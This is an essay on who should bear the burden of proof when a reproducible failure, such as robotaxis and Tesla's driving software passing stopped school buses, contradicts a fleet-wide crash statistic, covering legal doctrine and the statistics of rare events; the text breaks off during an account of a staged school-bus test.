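# Who must prove safety when one failure contradicts a statistical safety record

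## The dispute, and what a burden of proof is

A burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle a question. Courts apply such rules, and so do the agencies that decide whether a car, an aircraft or a piece of software may operate. The rule matters most when the two sides bring different kinds of evidence, as they often do in disputes over automated systems. The company cites a fleet-wide statistic, which is a rate of harm over all use of the system, such as injury crashes per million miles, while its critic points to a reproducible failure, one that recurs whenever somebody sets up the same conditions. Most examples so far come from automated driving, but the dispute has reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In June 2026, a single reported way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 led to two models being taken offline.

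Tesla's driving software is a simple example of the dispute. According to the news site Electrek, Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. But when campaigners in Austin tested the software, the car drove past a stopped school bus and hit child-size mannequins. The software made the same mistake eight times, according to Engadget's *Tesla blows past stopped school bus and hits kid-sized dummies*.

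Both statements can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and causes 80 injury crashes where human drivers would have caused 400. Suppose also that its software drives past every stopped school bus, that it meets one every 10,000 miles, and that one passing in a thousand injures a child. The fleet then commits 10,000 violations and injures ten children, who are already counted in the 80 crashes. It fails the school-bus test every time but still causes only a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers would. It would have to meet stopped buses about 33 times as often to lose that advantage entirely. The comparison therefore depends a good deal on exposure, meaning how often the fleet meets the situation, and a staged test does not measure that.

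Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, faces the same conflict with its driverless cars. They had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, and Waymo puts their rate of crashes with serious injury or worse 95 percent below its benchmark for human drivers. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which TechSpot covered in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Yet the cars kept passing stopped school buses. Austin's school district had 20 cases on video from the autumn of 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. Waymo updated the software that November and recalled it in December. A year later the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry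 into whether the fix had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA noted that most of the incidents had happened after the fix.

A crash rate can miss such failures. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. The software sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, records that nobody crashed, so the incident adds nothing to Waymo's crash count. Waymo has never treated its crash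 record and this kind of failure as incompatible. In a statement quoted in Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), it claimed twelve times fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers and admitted the fault in the same sentence.

### Three claims that sound alike

Much of the dispute comes from treating three different claims as one: that a system never does X, that it does X less often than the alternative, and that it is safe enough to allow.

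One failure refutes the claim "it never does X". The failure is an existence proof, which shows that the system can fail in a given way, however rarely it does. No finite number of successful trips can prove "never", because the next trip may be the exception. If companies had to prove "never", they would therefore lose every case regardless of the evidence.

"Less often than the alternative" is a claim about two rates, and one failure only adds one to a count. Testing the claim requires counting failures and opportunities to fail, both for the system and for whatever it would replace. It also matters what X stands for. After its November update, Waymo said that its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers do, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The 271 million miles of crash data do not establish that claim,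 which is specifically about school buses. The later incidents do not refute it, though they do refute any claim that the update had ended the problem. The five other vehicles in Austin suggest that the human rate may be bad, but investigators picked out that scene because a robotaxi broke the law, so it is not a representative sample of how people drive.

The third claim, "safe enough to allow", requires a judgment as well as a measurement, because somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable and whether it matters who suffers it. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen illustrate this with an imagined fleet that halves road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they treat a positive risk balance, meaning less total harm than whatever the system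 replaces, as necessary for acceptance but not sufficient. A single failure refutes "safe enough" only if a rule bars any system with that failure from operating. Without such a rule, the failure is one piece of evidence, and its weight depends on how often the situation arises and how bad the result is.

Public debate often confuses these claims. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that after each dramatic crash the public will ask whether a human driver would have avoided it, and will give the company no credit for the crashes that never happened. A regulator who reasoned the same way would be judging a crash rate by the number of crashes alone, without considering how much driving the cars had done.

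### The parts of a burden of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean more than one thing. The US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) separates the duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. Here, "burden of proof" means the burden of persuasion.

Brian Schaffer's case shows that the burden of proof can decide the outcome. His parents thought a Maryland school district's special-education plan for him was inadequate, and wanted the district to pay for his private school. The administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", or evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because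 it usually falls on whoever asks for relief. The Court added that very few cases are so evenly balanced. That may be right about school plans, but a dispute over a rare and severe failure is more likely to end in real doubt because there are few events to count.

The duty to produce evidence first is largely a matter of cost. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, model a dispute over whether some event X occurred, in which both sides know what the evidence shows and presenting it costs money. (They call this duty the "burden of proof", which is part of the slipperiness.) The side with the duty presents the evidence only if it is favourable, and the other side stays silent. The court can infer the truth from what it sees or from what it does not see, so the choice of side affects only the expense. The duty should fall on the plaintiff when

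P(X) × plaintiff's cost of showing X < P(not X) × defendant's cost of showing not-X.

Suppose an outsider would spend twenty times what the company would spend to get the driving logs before a court. Putting the burden of proof on the outsider is then cheaper only if the chance of a dangerous defect is below 1 in 21, a little under 5 percent. This assumes that both sides already know what the evidence shows. If a failure occurs only once in ten million miles, the company may not know either, and a court can then infer much less from its silence.

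The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence must be, is a separate matter. Hay and Spier treat it as a threshold, where the court accepts that X happened if it thinks the probability is above T percent. "Preponderance of the evidence", the ordinary civil standard, puts T at about 50, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" puts it far higher. The threshold does not determine who must produce evidence. If a company is known to hold a reliable recording of a crash and will not show it, a court may infer that the recording would hurt the company's case, even where T is 99.

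A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that holds until the other side produces enough evidence against it. Under the federal rule, *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* in the U.S. Code, a presumption requires the party it disfavours to produce evidence but does not shift the burden of persuasion. Under Rule 301 of the Idaho Rules of Evidence, the court must treat the presumed fact as proved unless that party produces evidence from which reasonable minds could conclude that the fact is not so. If a law presumed that any vehicle with a reproducible failure was unsafe, a critic's film of such a failure would require the company to respond with evidence. If the company then produced credible tests of a repair, for example, the critic would still have to persuade the court that the vehicle was unsafe.

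The last part is the default, which is what happens while the question is undecided. In special education disputes like the Schaffers', Congress set the default by statute, and the child stays in the current placement during the dispute. In Waymo's case, the default was that service continued. Axios reported that authorities in Texas asked the company to suspend service in school districts and that Waymo declined, so its cars were still driving in Austin the following January.

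An invented case shows the effect of the default separately from the burden of proof. A town's driverless shuttle has injured people at half the rate of the buses it replaced. A parent films it ignoring a crossing guard's stop sign, five times in five attempts, and asks the town to withdraw it. The parent has the burden of proof, and the standard is "more likely than not". After nine months, the inquiry finds the evidence evenly balanced, so the parent loses. If the default is that the shuttle runs, it keeps carrying passengers through guarded crossings during those nine months. If the default is that it stays off, the town uses buses until the inquiry ends and, if the company's figures are right, has twice as many injuries in that time, even though the evidence and verdict are the same. If the inquiry never reaches a finding, the burden of proof is never applied, and the default alone decides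 whether the shuttle runs.

### Permission, withdrawal and compensation

The burden of proof arises in three decisions: whether a system may start operating, whether it must stop after a failure, and whether the company owes a victim money. The burden need not fall on the same party in all three.

Before a system starts operating, the developer is the one asking for a change. The developer also knows the design and has run the tests, while critics have no public record to examine. Both considerations put the burden of proof on the developer. A German ethics commission took this position in 2017, when it called licensing unjustifiable unless the system was expected to cause less harm than human driving. Koopman and Widen trace the positive risk balance to this rule.

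Once the system is running, the regulator or critic who wants it stopped is the party asking for change. LexPlug's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* explains that the proponent of an order in a US agency hearing has the burden of persuasion, and that the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let benefits claimants win when the evidence was even. The test for withdrawing a system may also differ from the test for permitting it. The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, interprets as "not dangerous enough to be recalled". He compares this to food that is non-toxic but not necessarily edible. A system could therefore be too doubtful to license but not dangerous enough to recall if it were already in use.

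The best argument for keeping the burden of proof on the company after a failure is that the company still holds most of the facts. The Supreme Court considered a version of this argument in the Schaffer case. It accepted that fairness can relieve a party of proving what only the opponent knows, but it found that the parents could inspect the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. By that reasoning, critics have a weaker case for being relieved of the burden as companies open their logs to outsiders.

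A compensation claim concerns one past injury. The plaintiff ordinarily has to prove the claim, and the fleet's average safety record is weak evidence of whether one of its cars caused this injury through a fault for which the company is liable. An award does not by itself take any cars off the road, so a legislature could reasonably make it easy for victims to collect while keeping it hard to shut down the same fleet.

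### The two errors

Any of these rules will sometimes clear an unsafe system and sometimes stop a safe one. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, describes two people who draw opposite lessons from drug trials. A neurosurgeon points out that researchers end a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, and wants driverless cars to spread quickly. A co-author of the book *Driving Intelligence* objects that a drug trial with so many deaths would have been halted. The second analogy is weaker, because deaths in a trial count against a drug only by comparison with the patients who did not get it. Still, each is warning about a real error, the neurosurgeon about delaying a safe system and the co-author about allowing an unsafe one.

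The standard of proof balances the harm of leaving an unsafe system in use, L, against the harm of stopping a safe one, S. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, stopping it does less expected harm when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × S, or when p is greater than S / (S + L). If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 percent. If leaving an unsafe system in use is nine times as harmful as stopping a safe one, the threshold is 10 percent. The neurosurgeon, with 39,000 American road deaths a year in mind, would set S high, but people who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about S.

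## What a fleet-wide safety statistic can prove

A claim such as "82 percent fewer injury crashes" compares the automated fleet's crashes per mile with human drivers' crashes per mile. Nearly all of the dispute is about whether the two rates cover the same kind of crash on the same kind of road.

Waymo publishes its comparison with human drivers on its online safety data hub. Its data on the fleet's crashes come from reports that NHTSA requires of every company running automated vehicles. The human crash rate comes from police records and state mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury count, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

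The comparison also depends on whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Waymo's researchers point out that American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts how often its own cars crash, so 3.3 is the fair comparison. Using 1.9 makes an average fleet look more than 70 percent worse than average.

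Finally, the comparison needs an interval that allows for chance. Waymo's published percentages imply three crashes with serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, where the benchmark predicts about 58. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A count of three is then compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 85 to 99 percent. For injury crashes (183 against about 1,024), the range is narrower, from 79 to 85 percent. These intervals account only for chance, so they would be just as narrow if the benchmark were badly wrong.

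### The rule of three

A fleet with no deaths at all has not shown that its death rate is zero. Suppose its true rate is λ deaths per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance at 5 percent and solve for λ:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

After n miles without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A taxi company with no deaths in 30 million miles can rule out a death rate higher than one per 10 million miles, which is ten times the usual human rate.

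The best-known use of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which would take a test fleet of 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough for the equivalent claim about injuries.

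The 275 million mile figure applies only if the fleet has had no deaths. One death raises the upper bound on the fatality rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of miles driven, so the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

The same report gives a much larger figure, 8.8 billion miles, for how far a fleet must drive before anyone can measure its death rate to within 20 percent. The relative error of a count x is about 1.96/√x, so an error of 20 percent requires 96 deaths, which take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. People often quote this figure as the distance needed to prove that the cars are safe, but a regulator deciding whether a fleet beats human drivers does not need to know its death rate that precisely. A rough measurement is enough if the fleet is far better.

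Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles a fleet must drive to be compared directly with human drivers. If its true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, it must drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing a significant difference, and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. If its rate is 5 percent lower, it needs 215 billion. The requirement falls quickly as the advantage grows. By the same formula, a fleet with half the human death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion miles.

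Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. That conclusion has held up better than their assumptions about the fleets. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Waymo now drives that far in a few days, but only because regulators let it carry passengers without a driver. If regulators required 275 million death-free miles before granting permission, a company could hardly collect that evidence without already having permission. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended pilot programmes, and rules that regulators revise as the results come in.

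### Waymo's record and its benchmark

Waymo's results have been stable as its mileage has grown. Through March 2026, Waymo (2026) counted just over 220 million driverless miles, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than the benchmark predicts and 82 percent fewer causing any injury. Three months and some 50 million miles later, the reductions were 95 and 82 percent. In collisions between vehicles, the advantage is largest at intersections, where Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes, against an expected 404. It is smallest in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. Waymo's cars hit and injured pedestrians in seven crashes, against an expected 93.

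The figures for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists its serious-injury rate in Atlanta as 100 percent below the benchmark because no such crash had happened there in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. By the rule of three, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, above the Atlanta benchmark of 0.22.

The hub's method comes from papers that Waymo researchers published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, first covering 7.1 million miles and later 56.7 million. Peer reviewers can check the method, but they do not audit Waymo's crash reports or odometers.

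The independent study mentioned earlier came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 federal crash records for all companies from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property, cars under manual control and incidents that were not actual crashes, which left 736. They then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. For 22 percent, the answer was yes or possibly. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 0.32 times that of human drivers (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.40), and their injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

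This approach relies on judgment, but it does not require guessing how many crashes human drivers hide. Teoh and colleagues also counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own analyses, in a statement quoted by Streetsblog USA (2026).

The other group is the reinsurer Swiss Re, which studied insurance claims with Waymo. Claims depend partly on who was responsible, which the crash counts exclude by design. In the first study, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. In the second, over 25 million miles, the reductions were 88 percent for property damage and 92 percent for bodily injury. Compared only with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were still 86 and 90 percent. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), an essay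 in a transport newsletter, calls these results especially credible because a reinsurer prices risk with its own money. The point about Swiss Re's incentives is fair, but Waymo employees co-wrote both studies.

All of these comparisons favour Waymo, but their estimates of how safe human drivers are differ. The table below gives injury crashes per million miles from the data hub and from Teoh and colleagues.

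| City | Waymo cars (data hub) | Human drivers (data hub) | Waymo cars (Teoh and colleagues) | Human drivers (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is more than five times as high as the one Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Teoh and colleagues also warn that the official mileage estimates for San Francisco and Phoenix changed sharply in 2024, perhaps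 because of an error.

This choice affects the size of the benefit much more than whether there is one. The comparison least favourable to Waymo uses the higher count of its own injury crashes (0.67 per million miles) and the lower human rate (1.49). This is unfair to Waymo because it includes every reported robotaxi injury crash but only the human crashes that police recorded. Waymo's rate is still 55 percent lower, but the number of crashes avoided over 271.3 million miles falls from 841 to about 220. In September 2026, Waymo announced that the data were "unequivocal" and that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The evidence for a reduction is strong, but the evidence for that number is much weaker.

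Critics also object that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept both "how people drive" and "how well a person could drive" as legitimate comparisons. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. It does compare its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in simulations. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but it cannot determine what a passenger or pedestrian is entitled to expect.

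The injury figures are also harder to interpret because nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle have fallen by the same 82 percent. This is a good reason to doubt that empty cars explain most of the result.

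### Tesla's figures

Tesla's safety statistic covers far more miles than Waymo's, so chance is the smallest problem with it. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports that Teslas in North America had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on. A count that large has a sampling error of only about 7 percent.

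The meaning of a crash rate depends on what it is compared with. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* reports Tesla's late-2025 figures of one major collision per 5.1 million miles with the software on, one per 2.3 million for Teslas driven manually with the standard safety features, and one per 699,000 for all US drivers. The software looks seven times safer than the average driver, but only about twice as safe as a person driving a similar car. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the cars behind Tesla's "US average" are more than 12 years old, and dismisses the report as "marketing puffery". The sevenfold figure does combine the effects of the software and of driving a newer car.

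The results also vary by road type. The trade site EVwire puts Tesla's 2025 reductions in major collisions at 45 percent on highways, 69 percent on arterial roads, 50 percent on urban roads and 40 percent on local streets, or improvements of 1.7 to 3.2 times. In Europe, Tesla's overall ratio fell from 5.2 to 4.1 as the data grew from 65 million to 102 million kilometres.

A change in the mix of roads can also make a fleet look less safe than it is. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) argues that crashes are rising faster than miles driven, but also reports that the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 percent. City streets have more crashes per mile, so the overall safety record would worsen somewhat even if the software had not changed. Separate crash rates for each road type would show how much of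 the decline came from the change in roads.

All of this driving is also supervised, so the statistic measures the software together with a driver who is supposed to correct it, and cannot show how the software would do alone. The same applies to the European tests on Tesla's *Article 39* page, where the company lists 793,000 supervised miles with no collision "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". That wording excludes collisions that Tesla attributes to something else, whereas Waymo counts every crash involving its cars, regardless of fault.

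Tesla's robotaxis offer a more direct test, but on a small sample. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) puts the number of reported crashes at 14 in about eight months. The service began with human safety monitors on board. In *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) compares those crashes with an estimated 800,000 miles driven, which gives one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles would predict three or four crashes over that distance. A second benchmark, one crash per 500,000 miles, would predict 1.6, so the robotaxis' crash rate is more than eight times that benchmark.

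Bad luck alone does not explain 14 crashes when 3.5 were expected, since the 95 percent interval for a count of 14 starts at 7.7. The comparison is still unreliable. One crash per 500,000 miles is close to the national rate when each crash is counted once, but counting each crashed vehicle gives about one per 300,000 miles. That correction alone reduces "eight times" to about five times.

Severity is the bigger problem, because two of the five latest crashes happened while the car was reversing at one or two miles per hour. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of the older federal reports too minor for most people to report. If the same share applied here, only three crashes would remain, against two or three for human drivers, and the difference could be luck. The share of minor crashes is probably lower here, since NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, the month the service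 started. Tesla could settle the matter by releasing its accounts of the crashes, which it has withheld as confidential business information. It did not respond to Gioino's questions. The 14 crashes do not support a claim that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers, but they also do not establish that the robotaxis are four times worse.

Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* that the company's AI chief cited this record as evidence of safety on an earnings call in July 2026. By the rule of three, 380,000 clean miles rule out only rates worse than one incident per 127,000 miles, at 95 percent confidence. If "notable" means something like a major collision, an average American driver would have a 58 percent chance of driving that far without one.

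### What a single death can show

Deaths are the harm people care about most, but the statistics on them are the weakest. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put the American rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its three crashes with serious injury or worse include any fatal ones, so it has had between zero and three fatal crashes, and only zero would satisfy the rule of three.

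Consider a simple example with invented numbers. A fleet drives 50 million miles and has one death, against a benchmark of one per 100 million. Its observed rate is twice the benchmark, and a headline could accurately report that the cars kill twice as often as human drivers. But a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would expect half a death over that distance, and its chance of at least one is

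1 − e^(−0.5) = 39 percent.

The death is therefore no reason to reject parity with human drivers. But if the company has claimed to be ten times safer, the expected number of deaths is 0.05. The chance of at least one is then 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 percent, so either something unlikely has happened or the claim is too strong.

Bayes' rule shows how much one death should change a person's belief about the fleet's safety. The chance of exactly one death is 30 percent if the fleet matches human drivers and 4.8 percent if it is ten times safer, so this outcome is 6.4 times as likely under parity. Someone who began 90 percent sure of the tenfold claim, and thought parity the only alternative, should still favour the claim but be only about 59 percent sure of it.

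That calculation assumes that nobody picked the fleet because of the death. If ten companies each ran a fleet ten times safer than human drivers, and each drove 50 million miles, the chance of at least one company having a death would be 39 percent. A critic would be wrong to then single out that company and quote the 5 percent figure. A company can bias the evidence the other way by choosing to publish while its record is still clean. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing benchmarks in advance and justifying the reporting period, which guards against both problems.

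Waymo's researchers have also tried to address the shortage of deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replacing one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes people cause, but it cannot reveal kinds that only software would cause, because the sample contains only human drivers' crashes.

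### Adding other evidence to the miles

The rule of three ignores everything known about a fleet except its mileage. In practice, engineers have also analysed the design, run simulations and watched earlier versions drive. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road record, but it normally requires a full prior, meaning a probability for every possible death rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, and when there are few events, the choice of prior can determine the result.

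Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, who study the reliability of safety-critical software, have applied a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, to autonomous vehicles. The assessor states only a belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90 percent sure that this fleet is at least ten times safer than human drivers". Many prior distributions fit that statement, so the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion and reports the resulting confidence.

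Let θ be the strength of the prior belief that the death rate is no higher than some very low rate ε, and let p be the benchmark. If the fleet drives n miles without a death, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above p. Bayes' rule then gives a guaranteed confidence that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark:

confidence ≥ θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

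An assessor who starts 90 percent sure that a fleet's fatality rate is at most a tenth of RAND's human rate needs 76 million death-free miles to become 95 percent sure that it is no higher than the human rate. An assessor who starts 50 percent sure needs 300 million miles, and one who starts 10 percent sure needs 524 million. Good prior evidence can therefore replace about 200 million of RAND's 275 million miles, but an assessor with doubts needs more miles than the rule of three gives.

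After a death, the method also requires the assessor to limit how safe the fleet could be. Without that limit, the worst prior would put the whole 90 percent on a fleet that can never kill anyone, and a single death would reduce that confidence to zero. In the example with a benchmark of one death per 100 million miles, if the assessor thinks the fleet can be at most a hundred times safer than human drivers, guaranteed confidence that it is at least as safe as they are rises from 90 to 93 percent after 50 million miles without a death, but falls to 11 percent after one death in the same distance.

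The 11 percent is a lower bound, and a reasonable best estimate would be higher. It is so low because the worst prior assumes an extremely safe fleet, for which a death is most surprising. A regulator might find that too harsh, but under this method the company must explain where its 90 percent comes from, and a critic can challenge that number directly. The extra evidence has to come from design analysis, simulation and tests, and a failure on the road can discredit all three. If the fatal crash exposes a fault that the analysis had ruled out, the assessor should reconsider the 90 percent itself as well as updating it.

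### A record of software that no longer exists

All these calculations treat the fleet as one system with one rate. But companies keep changing the software, and the average includes miles driven on older versions. Waymo pools all its miles because smaller samples would give weaker results, and points out that researchers have long combined several manufacturers' products when studying a feature such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown fast.

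That growth makes changes in common harms easier to detect. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month, which at its present rate would produce about 11 injury crashes. If a new version doubled the rate, there would be about 23, and the company would probably notice within a month or two. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer, with about 0.2 expected a month at the present rate and 0.4 at double that rate, so almost any version could go out of use before the difference appeared in its record.

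Independent checks come even later. Teoh and colleagues' July 2026 study covers crashes up to December 2024, before Waymo's school-bus update and most of the fleet's mileage. They say their method of reading every crash account will become unsustainable as incidents increase. Their statistics also cannot cover conditions outside the fleet's operating domain, meaning the places, road types, hours and weather in which the cars are allowed to drive. Neither the hub's comparison nor the IIHS study included freeways, and the hub's cities have little snow.

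The same difficulty arises within the operating domain when a group of crashes is small. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 1.19 times the human rate, but from only three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The hub's longer record is much more reassuring, with nine cyclist injury crashes where 65 were expected. The essay in Changing Lanes points out that the problem gets worse as cars improve. Safer cars produce fewer deaths, so proving anything about one district or one kind of road takes a larger sample.

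Before each release, Waymo tests the software against set criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It later uses its crash record to check that process, and does not claim that the record alone shows a new version is safe enough. This approach is reasonable, but it means that the record of 270 million miles is strong evidence about how the process has performed so far and only indirect evidence about a newly released version.

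### Who holds the miles

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, wrote in December 2025 that only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Outsiders can therefore count other companies' crashes but cannot calculate their crash rates.

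Critics have this problem as much as regulators do. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of Tesla's driverless Cybercab service. That would be a poor record over 100,000 miles but an excellent one over 10 million. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three deadly crashes that an investigation found in redacted federal records. Those records give the public little information about the circumstances or rate of such crashes.

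Waymo has answered the complaint about private data better than its competitors. Anyone can download its mileage by area, a list of its crashes with their federal report numbers, and the benchmark figures, and repeat the calculation. Waymo also notes that NHTSA can investigate if it suspects that a company is leaving crashes out. Waymo reports the mileage itself, and Teoh and colleagues had to rely on that figure too. But at the human crash rate, the 64 crashes in their study would correspond to about 16 million miles, so a mileage error could account for the result only if Waymo had reported three times the distance its cars really drove.

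Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, to record whether a person was supervising, and to stop companies from redacting whole accounts of crashes. A company can easily supply this information, but a critic would find it nearly impossible to reconstruct. On Hay and Spier's reasoning about costs, the company should have to produce it whenever it offers its average as evidence. A company that publishes a favourable ratio but withholds the miles or the crash accounts behind it has not met that duty, even if the ratio is correct.

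## What one reproducible failure can prove

A crash on the road usually happens in conditions that nobody recorded in full, so it is hard to tell a fault in the software from an unlucky moment. Repeating the event helps to separate the two. Suppose a car ignores a stopped school bus only once in a thousand encounters. Somebody who stages the encounter eight times will almost certainly see it stop every time, and has practically no chance of seeing eight failures. A failure that returns whenever someone recreates the conditions is therefore a defect in the engineer's sense, a fault in the product itself. (Courts have their own tests for a defect.)

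Every vehicle that runs the same software shares the defect. Eight tests of one car therefore reveal a good deal about every car with the same software, sensors and maps, whereas eight tests of one motorist would reveal little about other motorists. Engineers call a shared defect a common cause of failure, and it matters even when the average number of violators is unchanged. If ten drivers in a thousand always ignore stopped buses, a town has a small but steady number of violations. If an update has a 1 percent chance of making a thousand identical cars ignore stopped buses, the expected number of cars that do so is also ten, but the actual number will be either zero or a thousand. The company can, however, repair all thousand overnight.

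### Eight runs past a school bus

On June 12, 2025, the Dawn Project, a California safety group, tested Tesla's software in Austin with two protest groups, Tesla Takedown and ResistAustin. The Austin Chronicle reported that they borrowed a Model Y under Tesla's 48-hour test-drive offer and rented a school bus for the day. Arthur Maltin, the Dawn Project's coordinator, sat in the driver's seat, entered a route around the nearby streets and did not touch the steering wheel or brakes.

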